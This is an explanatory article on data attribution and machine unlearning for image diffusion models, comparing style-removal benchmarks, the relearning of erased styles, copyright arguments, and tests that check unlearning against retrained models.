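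Removing an ArtBench artist may also change so little because the average artist there has only 24 of the 50,000 pictures, perhaps too few for the ensemble to learn a personal style. Redundancy and scarcity would both produce a small radius, but they predict different results for an artist with many pictures in the data. Verma and colleagues count about 213,000 images of Van Gogh's work in one training set. Removing them all might considerably change a picture in his style, even in a very large generator. Dai and Gifford's experiments don't include an artist with that many images.

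### The copyright argument

To prove copying, a copyright owner normally has to show that the alleged copier had access to the work. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", since the generator would have produced the same image without the work. In an interview for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai noted the irony that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

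The argument has a weakness even apart from the law. The network did train on the work, and a removal test shows only that the work wasn't necessary, not that it wasn't used. In the invented example, a company could tell Anna that Bruno's pictures would have been enough, and then tell Bruno the same about Anna's. Dai concedes a version of this point, noting that if every artist objected and the company removed all the art, the model would not exist. Yavuz adds that a company could still be liable for the training itself, whatever its effect on a particular image.

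James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws a more modest conclusion in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). Courts could have used reliable attribution to determine whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. If attribution fails for the generators that matter, courts will need other ways to decide.

Some press coverage went further than the study. Gizmodo's *Artists want to prove their work was stolen by AI* reported that it is "impossible" to draw a causal link between an artist's body of work and the images a model creates. But Dai and Gifford write that large generators can still produce attributable images, including near-copies of training pictures, at a rate of about one in a million, and that their results don't rule out attribution to larger groups.

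### Why a style can matter when an artist does not

A preset style in UnlearnCanvas is one of these larger groups, so Dai and Gifford's findings don't directly contradict a benchmark that ranks styles by influence. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | UnlearnCanvas styles | ArtBench artists |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in a group | 400 | 24 on average |
| Share of the training data | 1.7% | 0.05% |
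| Starting weights | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Random |
| Query images | Made from descriptions of one style | Made without prompts |
| Measurement | Extra error on the original image | Change in the regenerated image |
| What the result keeps | Order of 16 styles | Largest change from any artist |

The share of the data differs by a factor of 35, but how the groups relate to each other probably matters more. Only one preset covers a picture in Dapple's coloured dots, whereas a painter usually has teachers, pupils and rivals in the same collection. The prompts also favour a large effect because they specify one particular style. Dai and Gifford's art ensembles generated whatever the noise led to, which needn't resemble any particular artist's work. Starting from Stable Diffusion, however, should make removing a style matter less.

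The measurements could disagree even on the same models, because removing an artist can worsen the fit without visibly changing the picture. Murata and colleagues report how well the rankings agree but not how large the removal scores are, so nobody outside the project knows whether the top-ranked styles had large effects.

Measuring the counterfactual radius on the existing style models would help settle this. It would require regenerating each of the 320 query images with all 16 retrained models, using the original noise and prompts, for a total of 5,120 images and probably a few hours on one processor. A second full model, trained with a different seed, would show how much the images change when no style is removed. Images that change no more than that under any removal could then be left out of the test, since their gold rankings carry little information about influence.

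## What agreement with retraining shows about unlearning, and what it leaves untested

If a company unlearns each artist in turn and its unlearned models rank the artists in the same order as retrained models do, the match doesn't show that the unlearned models have forgotten the artists' work. A model that imitated retraining perfectly would have forgotten the data and would also give the right ranking, but a model might rank the artists correctly without having forgotten. Murata and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They use unlearning only to estimate influence, and they advise against relying on it where someone has to verify that data is gone.

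Matching retraining's top class is weak evidence that the unlearned models have forgotten anything. On CIFAR-10, DAS matched it almost as often as the unlearned models did, and the similarity baseline wasn't far behind, although neither method changes the generator.

### What a matching order can hide

In the four-style example, unlearning Cubism has less than half the effect of retraining without it (18 against 40), yet Cubism still ranks first. Even if every unlearned model reproduced only 1% of the effect of retraining, every agreement measure would still be at its maximum.

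Someone could rank the styles using models that barely differ from the full model and would still produce every style on request. One small step of gradient ascent on a style's pictures worsens the model's fit to a query image roughly in proportion to the size of the step, so halving the step roughly halves every score and leaves the order of the styles unchanged. The ranking might or might not match the gold ranking well, but making the steps even smaller would not change how well it matches.

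For the same reason, the ranking test is a poor way to decide when to stop unlearning. On CIFAR-10, agreement on the top class barely changed between 20 and 50 epochs of unlearning, though the models presumably kept changing.

The rankings can also match even when unlearning damages the styles that should remain. Suppose unlearning any style lowers the ELBO of every image by an extra 100. In the four-style example, the correct scores of 40, 12, 1 and −2 become 140, 112, 101 and 98. The order is still right, but all four models now fit every image much worse than they should. The preservation loss is meant to prevent this, but Murata and colleagues publish only sample pictures from a few of the unlearned CIFAR-10 models, with no measure of image quality.

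Both problems would show up in a plot of the unlearned scores against the retrained ones, which needs no further training. If the unlearned models imitated retraining perfectly, the points would lie around a line through zero with a slope of 1. A flatter line would suggest incomplete forgetting, and a line that is too high would suggest general damage. The four-style example gives a slope of about 0.34 and an intercept of about 5. (Noise in the retrained scores also flattens the line, so a slope slightly below 1 needn't mean much.)

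### Erased styles that return

Even if the scores match in size, unlearning may have suppressed the style without removing it. The removal score measures the model's current responses to the test images and prompts, not how easily the style could return.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods and then fine-tuned the models on other images, as an ordinary user might. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of others. With ESD, a face classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 14% of the portraits before fine-tuning and 95% after. With UCE, which edits weights using a formula instead of training, the figure stayed below 1%. The problem was milder for the character Iron Man, who reappeared in 10% of the images after ESD.

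Artistic styles can return too. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example of an erased Van Gogh style reappearing after fine-tuning on unrelated data, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure how long an erasure lasts. When Zhang and colleagues erased six styles one after another, erasing the later styles partly brought back some of the earlier ones.

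In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to restore erased concepts from a few example images. Some concepts returned quickly and others slowly. The researchers suggest that a quick return means the unlearning method had only hidden the concept. A slow return isn't necessarily a good sign, because in their main comparison, the three methods whose erased concept was hardest to restore had also done the most harm to the quality of other images.

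Any capable generator can learn a new style from examples, so a style's return after fine-tuning doesn't by itself prove that the model still had it. Relearning the style faster than a retrained model learns it is evidence that the unlearned model kept some of it. The celebrity results are convincing without this comparison, because pictures of other people can't teach a model a face it has never seen. The comparison matters more for styles, and the 16 retrained style models make it possible. One could fine-tune the unlearned and retrained versions on the same few Cubism pictures and see which produces the style sooner.

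### Suppressing a style too thoroughly

A method can also block a style effectively and still rank the styles badly, because retraining without a style often removes less than blocking it does. For example, a model retrained without Crayon still learns Crayon's descriptor "energetic" from Abstractionism's captions. A method that trained the model to avoid whatever Crayon's descriptors evoke would also damage its response to "energetic" in Abstractionism prompts. Crayon would then get a high removal score on Abstractionism images to which it had contributed little, and might rank above styles that had contributed more.

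Similar overshooting may partly explain why ESD agreed with the gold ranking less often than ReTrack did on CIFAR-10.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, describe the underlying difficulty as missing targets. Many unlearning methods raise the model's loss on the forget set, but the loss on each picture should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model, and the developer doesn't know that level. For a picture with close relatives in the retain set, the loss may hardly need to rise. When they followed an image classifier through an unlearning run, different pictures reached their targets at different times, and many then overshot. By the standard of retraining, forgetting too much is as much an error as forgetting too little, though a developer who only wants the content gone might not mind.

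Their solution used data attribution to predict what a retrained classifier would output for each picture, then fine-tuned the existing classifier to match the predictions. This is the reverse of Murata and colleagues' approach, which used unlearning to do attribution. The result came close to retraining with a small fraction of the computation, not counting the large one-time computation needed to fit the predictor.

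### Removing the work or stopping the style

An artist might want a company to take certain works out of its model, or to stop the model from imitating the artist's style. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls these goals removal and suppression, and argues that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

Their example of removal without suppression is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so CommonCanvas is in effect a model retrained without them. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the data includes people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Suppression without removal is easier to find. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman leaves the generator unchanged, and the filter itself probably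 needs training on such pictures.

Retraining without an artist's work defines only the removal of that work, and the retrained model may still imitate the style because imitators' pictures and captions describing it may remain in the data. Agreement with the gold ranking is therefore the wrong evidence for an artist who wants the imitations to stop. That artist needs to know what the model produces on request, including for prompts that don't mention the artist's name. For someone who objects to the use of their data without consent, removal may matter more, and Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy.

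### Objections to retraining as the reference

Retraining is a sound standard for removal because data can't influence a model that never trained on it. It also provides a target for every image, so researchers can detect too little forgetting as well as too much, which a test that rewards any reduction in the style would miss.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues against defining unlearning by closeness to a retrained model's weights, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. Each training step depends only on an average over a small batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore alter the training log, replacing every batch that contained the unwanted data with one that doesn't but produces nearly the same update. The altered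 log would describe a training run that never used the data but arrived at the existing model. If unlearning only required weights that the retain set could have produced, the developer would have met the requirement without changing the model.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to verify deletion by inspecting a model. It is much less of a problem for a benchmark, because retraining without the data is such a procedure, and Murata and colleagues know which pictures went into the fine-tuning because they trained their own reference models. A company that supplied the reference models for a test of its own unlearning would need outside auditors.

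The dependence on the training recipe is harder to dismiss. What a model would have learned without Cubism depends on the network, the number of updates, the starting checkpoint and the random seed. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of reference models "somewhat arbitrary", since any procedure that ignores the forget set and yields a useful model could supply them. This seems right for deletion. If an artist withdrew their work and a company trained a different, better network without it, nobody could complain that the work was still in the model.

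The training recipe has to stay fixed when measuring influence, because if it changed along with the data, the removal score would combine the effects of both changes. The gold ranking therefore describes influence under one recipe. Retraining with a second reasonable recipe would show how much the order depends on that choice.

It isn't always clear what counts as keeping the training recipe the same. Murata and colleagues chose the caption descriptors by comparing all 60 styles, so each removed style may have slightly affected the captions of the other 59. Strictly removing a style would mean choosing the descriptors again without it. The effect is probably tiny here, but it could be larger if a developer had used an artist's pictures to design the whole training procedure.

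Someone also has to decide what belongs in the forget set, which is partly why Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks. A forget set of every copyrighted picture of Spiderman would miss pictures of people in Spiderman costumes, while one containing everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would be far too broad. Retraining provides a reference for whichever set someone chooses, but it can't determine what the set should include. That reference is enough for comparing unlearning methods on a benchmark with clear labels.

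Agreement with retraining may not be enough in court. Bogen and colleagues reject the defence that a model retrained without the artist's work still produces a similar picture. They point out that copies or derivative works may remain in the data. They also see a flaw in the artist's opposite argument, that the picture changed when the work was removed, because retraining on the same data can change it too.

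*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) makes the more practical objection that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, because the retrained model is unknown. The paper proposes a statistical independence condition that doesn't involve a retrained model, and proves that this condition, together with a limit on lost usefulness, implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense. The objection is a good reason to look for tests that work outside a benchmark, but closeness to retraining is still the goal in the proof.

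### Other tests and what they catch

The classifier checks in UnlearnCanvas score forgetting and retention separately. These are the average results of style erasure for three of the nine methods that Zhang and colleagues tested:

| Method | Erased style absent | Other styles correct | Subjects correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |

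ESD and UCE look equally good at forgetting, but after UCE the model drew the right subject less than half the time. The ranking test could miss this if UCE did about the same damage whichever style it erased. But UCE kept the erased celebrities from returning, while ESD failed that test badly. The two studies used different models and settings, but success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another.

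The forgetting score also has weaknesses. It is measured with ordinary prompts, and when Zhang and colleagues used prompts optimised to defeat the unlearning, it fell below 60% for all nine methods. They treat a higher score as better, although a retrained model might not reach 100%. Running the same classifier on images from the 16 retrained style models would show what score a faithfully unlearned model should get.

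Membership inference tests whether an attacker can tell which pictures a model trained on. In U-LiRA, a demanding version for classifiers, the attacker sees an unlearned model's output for a picture and guesses whether the picture came from the forget set or from data the model never used. If the unlearning worked, the attacker should be right only about half the time. But Georgiev and colleagues point out that a model with random outputs would also pass, because it treats all pictures alike.

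Applying this test to a whole style requires unseen pictures in the same style. Without them, even a perfectly unlearned model would fail, because it would fit the removed style worse than the styles it retained. Murata and colleagues used all 400 pictures of each style for training, so someone would have to make new ones by applying the same Fotor preset to other photographs. Even then, a model that had forgotten the individual pictures but retained the style could pass.

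A more direct approach is to compare the outputs of many unlearned models with those of many retrained ones. Georgiev and colleagues did this with 100 of each, using image classifiers. For each picture x they compared the distributions of the margin, a measure of how strongly a classifier favours the correct class:

KLoM(x) = KL divergence between the retrained models' margins on x and the unlearned models' margins on x

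A value of 0 means a perfect match with retraining. The evaluation covered pictures in the forget set, the retain set and a separate validation set. The reported figure is the 95th percentile, because a good average can hide pictures that match poorly. By this measure, earlier unlearning methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

The same comparison should work for a generator, with the image's ELBO in place of the margin. Suppose the ELBOs in the four-style example are averages over many models and, for both kinds of model, individual ELBOs are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation σ of 4. The divergence is then the squared difference between the averages, divided by 2σ².

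| Style removed | Average ELBO, retrained | Average ELBO, unlearned | KL divergence | Place, retrained | Place, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubism | −1040 | −1018 | 15.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dadaism | −1012 | −1009 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Crayon | −1001 | −1011 | 3.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bricks | −998 | −999 | 0.03 | 4 | 4 |

Unlearning imitates retraining least well for Cubism, yet the ranking test shows no error for that style. Dadaism is ranked wrongly even though its ELBO is close to the value from retraining.

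The drawback is that, at Murata and colleagues' speed, retraining 100 models for each of the 16 styles would take about six months on one processor. Retraining five for each style would take nine days and be enough to expose an error as large as the one for Cubism. The unlearned models should start from several full models, because Lanyon and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on the starting model's seed.

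The table compares these tests, including the check on score sizes and the relearning comparison suggested above.

| Test | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the gold ranking | Does unlearning put the styles in the same order as retraining? | Incomplete forgetting; damage shared by all the unlearned models |
| Sizes of the removal scores | Does unlearning a style weaken the fit as much as retraining does? | Styles that are hidden but easy to restore |
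| UnlearnCanvas scores | Is the style gone on request, and do other styles and subjects survive? | Forgetting more than retraining would; unusual prompts |
| Membership inference | Can an attacker tell removed pictures from unseen ones? | A ruined model; a style the model still knows |
| Output distributions | Do unlearned models respond like retrained ones, allowing for chance? | Untested images and prompts; later relearning |
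| Relearning speed | Does the style return faster than a retrained model learns it? | Damage to other styles, which can also slow relearning |
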